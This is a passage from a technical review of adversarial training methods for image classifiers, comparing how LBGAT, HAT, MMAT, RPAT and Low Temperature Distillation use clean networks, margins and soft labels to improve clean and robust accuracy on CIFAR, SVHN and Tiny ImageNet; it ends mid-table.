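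At $\alpha = 0$ the penalty vanishes and the written loss matches that of plain LBGAT, but the results differ. On CIFAR-100, plain LBGAT has 66.29% clean accuracy and 34.30% robust accuracy under PGD, while "LBGAT+TRADES, $\alpha = 0$" has 70.03% and 33.01%. BGAT shifts in the same direction, from 67.72% and 30.20% to 71.27% and 28.70%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference is largest on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy is 36.50% for plain LBGAT and 47.80% for the $\alpha = 0$ version.

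The most likely cause is the attack that generates the training images. In plain adversarial training, the attack maximizes the cross-entropy with the correct label, whereas in TRADES it maximizes the KL penalty, which does not use the label. Cui and colleagues mention that TRADES uses "a variant of PGD attack", and according to its repository, the code for *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* is partly based on TRADES. The $\alpha = 0$ runs therefore probably kept the TRADES attack after dropping the TRADES penalty. If so, the attack does not use the label either, and everything the robust network learns about the correct classes comes from the clean network.

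On CIFAR-100, plain LBGAT improves clean accuracy over plain adversarial training by 5.4 points, and the $\alpha = 0$ version improves it by 9.1 points. More than a third of the larger gain therefore seems to come from the change of attack and not from the clean network. Cui and colleagues report AutoAttack results for the $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 6$ versions but not for plain LBGAT. When the TRAIN researchers added LBGAT to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points under PGD but fell by 1.7 points under AutoAttack, although their version kept a cross-entropy term for the robust network.

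### What the clean network passes on

Cui and colleagues' main explanation is that the robust network inherits the clean network's class boundary. They argue that matching the logits penalises most heavily the images that the two networks classify differently. They add that PGD finds the point within the budget where the robust network's loss is highest, so if training brings that point to the correct side of the boundary, the original image must be there too, and clean accuracy is preserved.

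The robust network cannot copy the clean network's boundary. An ordinary clean network has 0% accuracy under PGD, so its boundary passes within the perturbation budget of practically every test image, and a network with the same boundary would be just as easy to fool. The loss instead transfers the clean network's logits at the training images. The robust network has to give roughly those logits throughout the area around each image, where the clean network's own logits change wildly, so the two boundaries must differ.

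The argument about the worst point within the budget is sound, but it cannot explain why LBGAT does better than plain adversarial training, where a low cross-entropy on the attacked image also implies a low cross-entropy on the original. It also covers only training images, whereas Yang and colleagues' results showed that the accuracy is lost on test images. Any explanation of LBGAT's advantage has to account for why the clean network's logits lead to better generalisation than hard labels do.

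A second explanation is that the clean network's logits, like other soft labels, encode sensible similarities between classes. A robust network could learn these similarities by itself, but it makes many more mistakes on clean images, so its ranking of classes is probably less reliable.

If similarities between classes matter, LBGAT should help more when there are more classes, and it does help more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Compared with a conventionally trained network, TRADES at $\alpha = 6$ has clean accuracy that is 10.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 22.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ recovers 3.3 of those points (30%) on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 (61%) on CIFAR-100. However, CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class, which alone could make extra information about each image more useful.

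Three ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of the method) provide evidence about these explanations. The first two used CIFAR-10 and a PGD attack.

| Version of LBGAT | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Standard | 57.55% |
| With cross-entropy for the robust network as well | 55.50% |
| With KL divergence in place of squared error | 56.10% |

Adding the correct label to the robust network's loss made the network about two points less robust. Cui and colleagues took this as evidence that the robust network needs to inherit the clean network's boundary undisturbed. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the hard label does harm by constantly pushing the network to be more confident. Training on a target that keeps the clean network's level of confidence but scrambles its logits for the wrong classes would help distinguish the two. If this target worked as well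 as the original logits, the limit on confidence would explain the benefit, whereas a worse result would show that the similarities between classes matter.

Replacing squared error with KL divergence lowered accuracy under PGD by about a point and a half. According to Cui and colleagues, KL makes the two networks' probability distributions agree, while squared error makes their boundaries agree. But two networks with the same probabilities always pick the same class, so a perfect match under KL also gives the same decisions. KL leaves free only a constant added to all the logits, which changes neither the probabilities nor the decisions. The two losses must therefore differ in how they affect training before the match is perfect, which the first author's later work addresses. Each ablation also reports only a single difference of about two points or less under PGD, and differences that small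 under PGD are weak evidence.

The third ablation tested whether the two networks could share most of their weights. They shared the convolutions, the layers that detect patterns in an image, but had separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between the convolutions. On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0$, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.05% to 24.02%. With $\alpha = 6$, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell from 29.34% to 27.26%. The features that suit clean images therefore seem to conflict with those that withstand attacks, as Tsipras and colleagues' theory would suggest. However, networks that share weights must have the same design, so this test can't have used the usual ResNet-18 to guide a WRN-34-10.

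### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

Cui and colleagues tested the same WRN-34-10 networks with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack, both at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the two attacks gave considerably different results.

| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, $\alpha = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.11% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, $\alpha = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% | 52.64% |
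| CIFAR-10, LBGAT, $\alpha = 0$ | 88.22% | 57.55% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10, LBGAT, $\alpha = 6$ | 81.98% | 57.78% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, $\alpha = 1$ | 62.37% | 25.31% | 22.24% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, $\alpha = 6$ | 56.50% | 30.93% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100, LBGAT, $\alpha = 0$ | 70.03% | 33.01% | 27.05% |
| CIFAR-100, LBGAT, $\alpha = 6$ | 60.43% | 35.50% | 29.34% |

LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.22 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100 over TRADES at its usual setting of 6. These differences amount to about 20 of 10,000 test images, and the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about half a point. Clean accuracy improves much more, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100.

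Compared with TRADES at $\alpha = 1$, a setting that gives up less clean accuracy, LBGAT has similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and is 4.8 points more robust. On CIFAR-100 it is better by 7.7 points on clean images and 4.8 under AutoAttack. LBGAT offers a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and whether the benefit appears as clean or robust accuracy depends on the TRADES setting used for comparison.

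At $\alpha = 6$, LBGAT clearly improves on TRADES on CIFAR-100, raising clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by about 2.5. On CIFAR-10 it gains half a point of robust accuracy but loses 2.9 points of clean accuracy, a poor exchange for a method intended to protect clean accuracy. The same $\alpha$ doesn't make the penalty equally strong in both methods, because TRADES adds it to a cross-entropy loss and LBGAT adds it to a squared error. A fair comparison would vary $\alpha$ in both methods and plot clean against robust accuracy.

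PGD overstated LBGAT's lead in every case. On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 6$, the lead over TRADES was 4.6 points under ordinary PGD, 3.1 when PGD attacked differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy, and 2.5 under AutoAttack. With $\alpha = 0$, the lead fell from 2.1 points under ordinary PGD to 0.2 under AutoAttack. TRADES can also appear more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes runs where this happened and attributes it to gradient masking.

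Cui and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on another network. They reported an advantage of 12.83 points over TRADES on CIFAR-100 when the source was a conventionally trained network. The supplement to *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the attack lowered accuracy from 56.51% to 55.52% for TRADES and from 70.03% to 68.35% for LBGAT. Neither lost more than two points, so the advantage comes from the difference in clean accuracy. The transferred attacks do help to rule out an obvious case of gradient masking. LBGAT kept 50.27% accuracy against adversarial examples computed on a TRADES network and 33.01% when PGD attacked it directly, whereas the transferred attack had been the stronger one against defensive distillation.

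The supplement also allows a comparison with plain adversarial training stopped near its best point. Rice and colleagues' WRN-34-20, a network twice as wide as the usual one, had 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ and the same architecture had 88.70% and 53.58%. LBGAT therefore keeps its clean accuracy gain of about three points even when the baseline is stopped at a good time, and the robust accuracy is again practically equal.

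On CIFAR-100, the wide network with $\alpha = 6$ reached 62.55% clean accuracy and 30.20% under AutoAttack. It topped the code repository's November 2020 list of methods without extra data, narrowly ahead of a much larger WRN-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues, which reached 60.86% and 30.03%. The repository also gives later results for LBGAT with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. With a WRN-34-10, adding LBGAT to AWP raised clean accuracy from 60.38% to 62.31% and robust accuracy from 28.86% to 30.44%, so on CIFAR-100 the clean network still helped when the baseline was stronger than TRADES. All of these robust networks are large, and LBGAT has since done poorly with small ones.

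For Tiny ImageNet, Cui and colleagues reported only PGD results, and they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 30.65% | 6.81% |
| ALP | 30.51% | 8.01% |
| TRADES, $\alpha = 6$ | 38.51% | 13.48% |
| LBGAT | 36.50% | 14.00% |
| LBGAT + ALP | 33.67% | 14.55% |
| LBGAT + TRADES, $\alpha = 0$ | 47.80% | 14.31% |
| LBGAT + TRADES, $\alpha = 6$ | 39.26% | 16.42% |

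LBGAT doubles the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training here, but that baseline has only about half the robust accuracy of TRADES. The $\alpha = 0$ version beats TRADES by 9.3 points on clean images and 0.8 under PGD. The 0.8-point gain is weak evidence of better robustness, since leads of one or two points under PGD nearly disappeared under AutoAttack on the CIFAR datasets. The gain in clean accuracy is much more reliable because measuring it doesn't involve an attack.

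### From squared error to a decoupled KL loss

The KL ablation did not explain why squared error worked better, since both losses train the model toward the same decisions. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gave a likely explanation by splitting the KL divergence into two parts.

Take two sets of logits, $a$ and $b$, with softmax probabilities $p$ and $q$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ sends a different gradient to each. For the logits $b$, the gradient is $q_j - p_j$, the same as for an ordinary cross-entropy that uses $p$ as a soft label. For the logits $a$, it is

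$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k \big[(a_j - a_k) - (b_j - b_k)\big]$$

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error,

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k \big[(a_j - a_k) - (b_j - b_k)\big]^2$$

provided that the weights $p_j p_k$ and the logits $b$ count as constants. For training purposes, then, the KL divergence is a soft-label cross-entropy that moves $b$ plus a weighted squared error that moves $a$. The squared error compares the gaps between pairs of logits, so adding a constant to all the logits has no effect.

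The dog photograph used earlier to illustrate soft labels had probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% for dog, cat and truck. KL gives the gap between dog and cat a weight of about 0.018 and the gap between cat and truck a weight of about 0.000006, roughly 3,000 times smaller. Even the larger weight is small, because the network is already confident. KL therefore has almost no effect on the logits of the wrong classes, which contain the information about class similarities. LBGAT's squared error gives every logit the same weight, however confident the network is. This difference may be why squared error did better in the ablation, and it makes the class-similarity explanation somewhat more plausible.

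The first of Cui, Tian and colleagues' two changes removes an asymmetry between $a$ and $b$ by letting the weighted squared error pass gradients through $b$ as well as $a$. In ordinary distillation $a$ comes from a fixed teacher, so under the original loss the squared error trains nothing and the student learns only from the soft-label cross-entropy. The new loss also trains the student directly to match the teacher's logit gaps. In TRADES both outputs come from a network that is still learning, so both parts of the original loss are active, but the squared error passes gradients only through the output for the clean image. The change adds gradients through the output for the attacked image, much as LBGAT's squared error trains both of its networks.

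The other change replaces the weights. The standard loss takes them from the network's probabilities for one image, so a badly misjudged image emphasises the wrong pairs of classes. The new loss averages the probabilities over all images of the same class, so a single odd photograph of a dog no longer determines which gaps matter.

The resulting method was announced in the LBGAT code repository as a new state of the art in adversarial robustness. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, by Cui, Zhu and colleagues, later built on the same decomposition. When the new loss replaces the KL penalty in TRADES, one network supplies both outputs, so any improvement comes from the form of the loss and not from a clean teacher. LBGAT had changed both the source of the targets and the loss used to match them. Using KL as the matching loss in LBGAT while keeping the clean network lowered robust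 accuracy under PGD by 1.45 points, which suggests that the matching loss accounts for part of LBGAT's advantage.

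## Helper-based adversarial training: extra examples labelled by a clean network

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) gives a frozen clean network attacked images, whereas LBGAT gives its clean network only unmodified ones. HAT then uses the clean network's predictions, including its mistakes, to label extra training examples that lie outside the perturbation budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) developed the method in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* to stop adversarial training from pushing the decision boundary further away than robustness requires.

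### Margins wider than the budget

To withstand every attack of size up to $\varepsilon$ on an image, a network needs a decision boundary more than $\varepsilon$ away from the image in every direction. A larger margin does not improve robust accuracy at that attack size. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined how the boundary changes during adversarial training and found that the margin grows more than necessary along certain adversarial directions. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this excess margin.

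The claim concerns the margin along a direction, which can be much larger than the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022), which builds on the finding, defines the margin of an image $x$ along a unit vector $v$ as the smallest $|a|$ for which $x + av$ lies on the boundary. An adversarial direction is the perturbation $r$ that PGD finds, scaled to unit length. Measuring the margin therefore means running an attack to find the direction, then searching along that line for the point where the predicted class changes. If $r$ uses the whole perturbation budget, the margin can conveniently be measured in multiples of the length of $r$. A margin slightly above 1 is then enough along that line, and a margin of 3 is excessive. An image can have an excessive margin in one direction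 while the boundary is still too close in another.

Earlier work focused mostly on margins that were too small. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), ordinary training increases the smallest margin but reduces the average one, which hurts robustness, and a penalty that favours a larger average margin improves it. The HAT paper adds that adversarial training increases the margin too much along some directions.

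A boundary that is too far away may reduce accuracy because the network moves it outward by becoming less sensitive to the direction $r$, and then ignores the same kind of change in other images, where it is useful evidence about the class. Excessive margin would then be another form of the loss of fragile features that Tsipras and colleagues described. This is more plausible than the simplest explanation, which is that the region the network assigns to "dog" expands until it covers some cats. On CIFAR-10, that can't be literally true of a boundary at three budgets, because Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that even the closest training images with different labels are nearly seven budgets apart.

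### The extra example and its label

HAT starts with a conventionally trained network that stays fixed. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, PGD attacks the robust network to find a perturbation $r$ within the budget, as in TRADES. Doubling this perturbation gives the helper example, $x + 2r$, without further attack steps. With the usual budget of 8/255, a pixel in the helper example can differ from the original by up to 16/255.

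The full loss, in the form that both Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, and Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, give, is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+r)\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+2r), \tilde y\big)$$

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_k\, c_k(x+r)$$

where $f$ is the robust network's vector of probabilities and $c_k$ are the clean network's logits. The first two terms are the TRADES loss. The third trains the robust network to assign the helper example to the class $\tilde y$.

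The formula labels the helper example with the clean network's prediction for $x+r$, the ordinary attacked image, rather than its prediction for the helper example itself. The robust network thus has to keep its prediction under the perturbation $r$ but change it under $2r$. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write that the extra term encourages the network to be invariant to attacks up to the budget, but less so beyond it.

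The helper examples are wrongly labelled, as Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe them, only when $r$ fools the clean network. Clean networks are fragile, so $r$ probably will, but it may not, because PGD optimised it against the robust network. When the clean network still classifies the image as a dog, $\tilde y$ is the correct label, and the third term pushes the boundary out past two budgets instead of pulling it in. HAT therefore reduces the margin only along directions that change a clean network's prediction to another class.

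The example commands in Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code repository train a ResNet-18 conventionally for 50 epochs, and then a robust ResNet-18 for another 50 with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. During robust training, each batch needs one extra forward pass through the clean network, plus one extra forward and backward pass through the robust network for the helper examples, which adds only modestly to the computation when the attack takes ten steps.

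### A boundary at three times the budget

A one-dimensional example shows how the three terms interact. Take a dog photograph and consider only the line from it along $r$, with position $t$ measured in budgets. The original image is at $t=0$, the attacked image at 1 and the helper example at 2. Suppose that there are two classes, dog and cat, that the boundary is at position $b$, and that the dog logit's lead over the cat logit falls by 2 for every budget travelled. The robust network's probability for dog is then

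$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(b-t)}}$$

Adversarial training has left the boundary at $b = 3$. The clean network classifies the attacked image as a cat, so the helper example has the label "cat". The robust network assigns only 11.9% probability to that label for the helper example, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.13, by far the largest of the three losses.

The derivative of each term with respect to $b$ measures how strongly that term moves the boundary. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the two TRADES terms push the boundary outward with a combined strength of 0.06, and the helper term pulls it inward with a strength of 0.88. As the boundary approaches the original image, the outward push grows and the inward pull weakens, until they balance at about $b = 1.9$.

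| Probability of dog | Original image | Attacked image | Helper example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 3 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Boundary at 1.9 | 97.8% | 85.8% | 45.0% |

The network still classifies the attacked image correctly, but less confidently. The TRADES terms keep pushing the boundary outward, more and more weakly, however far away it already is. In this example, only the helper term pulls the boundary back.

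The two weights work against each other:

| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Where the boundary settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.1 budgets |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 budgets |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 budgets |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.2 budgets |

$\gamma$ would have to be about 4.6, nine times the repository's setting, to bring the boundary all the way to the edge of the budget. This suggests some room for error in choosing $\gamma$, at least along a line where the margin starts out too large. But the example fixes how quickly the logits change, while a real network can also fit both the attacked image and the helper example by changing its logits abruptly between them. A real network also has to fit thousands of such pairs with one set of weights, so pulling the boundary in along one line may bring it too close somewhere else.

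If the clean network had labelled the attacked image a dog, the helper term would have pushed the boundary outward with a strength of 0.12, tripling the total outward push.

### One hard label as knowledge transfer

HAT transfers knowledge only in a narrow sense, because the robust network receives just the clean network's predicted class for each extra example. On CIFAR-10 this is one class out of ten, or at most 3.3 bits, whereas LBGAT trains the robust network to match all ten of the clean network's logits for each image. HAT's label omits the clean network's confidence and its ranking of the other classes, so the method cannot use most of the information about similar classes that makes soft labels useful in ordinary distillation.

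The label indicates which class a perturbation leads towards. If a slight change to an image of a dog makes a conventional network classify it as a cat, that change probably resembles something that distinguishes cats from dogs in the training data, even if people can't see it. The robust network has to ignore the change within the budget, but the helper example trains it to predict a particular class when the same change is larger.

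Other sources of labels would have different effects. The correct label $y$ would turn the helper term into a mild form of adversarial training at twice the budget, which moves the boundary the wrong way. The robust network's own prediction for $x+r$ would often do the same, because the rest of the loss trains it to classify that image correctly. A randomly chosen wrong class would pull the boundary in but give no information about what lies beyond it. Comparing random wrong labels with the clean network's labels is therefore the best way to test whether HAT transfers knowledge or only limits the margin, in which case the clean network would be unnecessary.

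### Results without additional data

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli publish the following results for networks trained without extra images. Their evaluation code measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and PreActResNet-18 is a ResNet-18 with the layers in each block reordered.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 84.90% | 49.08% |
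| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12/255 | 79.30% | 33.47% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 93.08% | 52.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 52.60% | 18.14% |

They conclude that HAT notably improves clean accuracy without compromising robustness and offers a better trade-off than existing defences. The CIFAR-10 result is good for a small network. For a rough comparison, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained ResNet-18s on the same dataset and measured 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training, and 79.67% and 47.62% for TRADES. HAT scores higher on both measures, but the training recipes differ, and in this field the recipe alone can change results by a few percentage points.

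Different settings complicate any comparison between HAT and TRADES. HAT's $\beta$ of 2.5 is less than half the usual TRADES setting of 6, and lowering $\beta$ raises clean accuracy even without a helper term, but it also lowers robust accuracy. The helper term's contribution would therefore be to prevent that fall in robust accuracy. Later reruns by other researchers are less uniformly favourable to HAT. Liang and colleagues found HAT 4.4 points above TRADES on clean CIFAR-10 images but 1.1 points below it under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 Yang, Kong and Kim measured HAT's clean accuracy at 1.8 points below that of TRADES.

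Lyons Keenan and colleagues added the helper term to a network that both classifies inputs and detects those unlike its training data, and reported that the term appreciably improved performance.

Extra examples of this kind can also offset the loss of clean accuracy caused by remedies for robust overfitting, such as early stopping, which often reduce it further than standard adversarial training does. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, a 2022 workshop paper, Hameed and Buesser combined several of these remedies with "helper adversarial examples", which they obtained with little extra computation while generating the usual ones. The helper examples raised clean accuracy without compromising robust accuracy. This result supports HAT's practical idea that a few well-placed extra examples can recover accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether excessive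 margin caused the loss.

### A different budget for each image

Liang and colleagues accept that adversarial training creates excessive margins but trace the problem to using one budget for every image. When they raised the training budget step by step, each increase added less robust accuracy, while clean accuracy kept falling. They argue that a budget suited to an image far from the boundary is too large for one close to it, because the attack moves the closer image in among the natural images of another class.

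Liang and colleagues' method, moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT), uses a network that has already gone through adversarial training to set a perturbation budget for each training image. Images that this network misclassifies get a budget of zero, so the new network trains on them unmodified. For the rest, the researchers first estimated each image's margin with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. They then set budgets of 5/255 for the images nearest the boundary, 10/255 for the middle group and 15/255 for those furthest away. Because computing margins is slow, in practice they used the network's largest logit instead, which tends to be higher for images with larger margins.

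MMAT also has a teacher, a network trained adversarially at 6/255, slightly below the usual budget. The new network matches this teacher's logits on clean images. Liang and colleagues wanted a weak robust teacher because its boundary stays closer to that of a conventionally trained network. When they tried teachers with more robustness and less clean accuracy, the student also gained robustness and lost clean accuracy.

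The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a PreActResNet-18 on SVHN.

| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 83.50% | 52.69% | 47.67% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.57% | 52.90% | 48.33% |
| CIFAR-10, MMAT | 85.32% | 55.58% | 48.49% |
| SVHN, plain adversarial training | 92.47% | 58.52% | 50.12% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.25% | 60.83% | 53.44% |
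| SVHN, MMAT | 93.45% | 62.20% | 52.13% |

MMAT has the best clean accuracy here on both datasets. Its lead in robust accuracy over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 2.9 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack, much as LBGAT's lead did. Part of the PGD gain may come from a loss term that penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. MART, an earlier method with the same term, gained 2.6 points under PGD in the same tests but only 0.4 under AutoAttack. On SVHN, TRADES is more robust than MMAT under AutoAttack, despite the MMAT paper's claim of state-of-the-art robustness on that dataset.

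The ablations only partly support the explanation. If large budgets near the boundary destroyed clean accuracy, reducing them should restore it. But cutting the lowest budget from 7/255 to 3/255 raised clean accuracy only from 84.77% to 85.15%, and 5/255 did slightly better than either. Moving more images into the low-budget group had a much larger effect. It raised clean accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71% but lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 55.58% to 52.13%, which looks like the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

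Liang and colleagues also compared the margins of 10,000 training images across methods. TRADES had the fewest images with small margins and the most with large ones, and its clean accuracy was lower than that of plain adversarial training, as the excessive-margin account predicts. MMAT, however, had generally larger margins than plain adversarial training and also higher clean accuracy, so a larger margin need not lower accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, because their claim concerns certain adversarial directions, whereas DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest boundary. Testing their claim would require measuring the directional margins of several methods and checking whether these predict clean accuracy better than the shortest distances do.

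### Hard examples and over-learning

In a rival explanation, Wang and Liu argue that a network misclassifies some attacked images after adversarial training because it has learned them too well. Researchers had generally assumed that the network hadn't learned these images well enough, and that training it to fit them makes the boundary too complicated.

Their evidence comes from ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. They measured how far an attack moves the logits, using the mean squared difference between the logits for the clean and perturbed images, and compared successful attacks with failed ones. In a conventionally trained network under random perturbations, the logits moved further on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, as expected. In an adversarially trained network under a 20-step PGD attack, the logits moved less on misclassified images.

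Wang and Liu infer that the network already responds almost identically to the clean and attacked versions of these difficult images, so further training to make the responses match is wasted. Worse, it trains the network to ignore the perturbation as noise, when a gradual response to it could help place the boundary at a suitable distance.

The measurement has a simpler interpretation. Suppose the dog logit leads the cat logit by 6 on one photograph of a dog and by 1 on another. If an attack on the first lowers the dog logit by 2 and raises the cat logit by 2, the lead falls to 2 and the network is still right. If an attack on the second moves each logit by only 1, the cat logit ends up ahead by 1 and the network is wrong, even though its logits moved less. In Liang and colleagues' networks, images close to the boundary did tend to have smaller logits, so comparing absolute changes may mostly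 reflect the network's low confidence on the clean images. The network would then have learned too little about those images, even if it has learned to ignore the perturbation. Dividing each change by the initial lead would help to separate the two interpretations.

Wang and Liu's remedy is a penalty called robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), which asks the logits to change at a steady rate between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. In its default form it uses the point halfway between them, $\tilde x$, and penalises the mean squared difference between

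$$\frac{z(\tilde x) - z(x)}{1/2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde x)}{1/2}$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits. The penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the two ends. It needs no second network. The table shows its effect on a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and base method | Clean, without and with RPAT | AutoAttack, without and with RPAT |
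|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 56.56% → 58.22% | 25.02% → 24.88% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39% → 57.50% | 24.51% → 25.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 46.32% → 47.68% | 17.07% → 17.77% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75% → 48.77% | 16.60% → 16.92% |

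Clean accuracy rises by 0.3 to 2.1 points in every row, and robust accuracy either rises or barely changes. The gains are modest, but RPAT uses only one network, so it is a useful baseline for any method that adds a second. Wang and Liu compared an extended version with twelve other methods, but not with HAT or LBGAT.

The gains don't establish the over-learning explanation, because RPAT applies the penalty to all images, not only to those on which the defence fails, and a smoother response to perturbations could help for other reasons. The explanation is also compatible with excessive margins. Wang and Liu think the boundary is too close to some images, while Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli think it is too far away along some directions, and one network could easily have both problems. Both remedies assume that a robust network should respond at least slightly to a perturbation. HAT trains for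 a response only beyond the budget, whereas RPAT trains for one that builds up steadily within it.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee and colleagues (2025) find that removing some hard images from adversarial training can make a network more robust. They prove, in a simplified two-class model, that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. This explains the conflict between clean and robust accuracy by which images are in the training set, without referring to margins along particular directions. Because it is difficult to decide how many images to remove, Lee and colleagues keep them all and soften their labels, with harder images getting more probability spread over the other classes.

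## Soft labels from a fixed clean teacher, and why network size matters

HAT takes only a predicted class from its clean network. A frozen clean network can also supply a full set of class probabilities for each training image, which replace the hard label in the adversarial training loss. Two methods that do this reportedly improve both clean and robust accuracy. Other researchers found that a clean teacher made the student less robust. One proposed explanation is that small networks cannot reproduce a clean teacher's outputs under attack.

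### Low Temperature Distillation

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, begin by arguing that hard labels misdescribe many images. CIFAR-10 puts automobiles and trucks in separate classes, though they look alike. ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Their method, Low Temperature Distillation (LTD), changes one term of the TRADES loss. Let $c(x)$ be the clean network's logits and $f(x)$ the student's probabilities. The student minimises

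$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \mathrm{softmax}(c(x)/\tau)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term uses the teacher's soft label at temperature $\tau$ instead of the hard label used in TRADES. The second term is the TRADES penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ of about 6. The attack that produces $x'$ still uses the hard label. The teacher and student have the same architecture, and the teacher's clean accuracy is at least 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100.

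Chen and Lee apply the temperature only to the teacher. The student's temperature is the same in training and deployment, so its logits do not change scale between the two, unlike in defensive distillation.

For the dog photograph from earlier, the teacher's logits are 8 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck. At $\tau = 5$ the soft label is 60.6% dog, 27.2% cat and 12.2% truck. A student that matches this label at temperature 1 has a dog logit only 0.8 above its cat logit, compared with the teacher's lead of 4. The student therefore has to maintain a much smaller lead across the whole perturbation budget, and its softmax stays far from saturation.

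Chen and Lee varied the teacher's temperature for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Label for the clean image | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label (published TRADES result) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Teacher, $\tau = 1$ | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Teacher, $\tau = 5$ | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Teacher, $\tau = 10$ | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| Teacher, $\tau = 12$ | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| Teacher, $\tau = 15$ | 94.72% | 0.00% |

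Training at the best temperature beats the published TRADES results by 1.3 points on clean images and 2.0 points under AutoAttack. Some of this gain probably comes from the training settings. Conventional CIFAR-10 networks are so confident that their labels at temperature 1 are almost hard labels, so the $\tau = 1$ run closely approximates TRADES with Chen and Lee's settings. Compared with that run, softening the labels adds 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

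At $\tau = 15$ the student had almost 100% robust accuracy during training and none under AutoAttack, a clear case of gradient masking. Chen and Lee compare this with the inflated logits of defensive distillation and also attribute it to the probability that a high temperature gives to irrelevant classes. The student's temperature was fixed in this run too, so fixing it is not enough to prevent gradient masking, and the teacher's temperature also has to stay low.

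They also combined LTD with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and tested it on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. The baselines are other researchers' published results.

| Dataset and network | Clean, baseline and LTD | AutoAttack, baseline and LTD |
|---|---|---|
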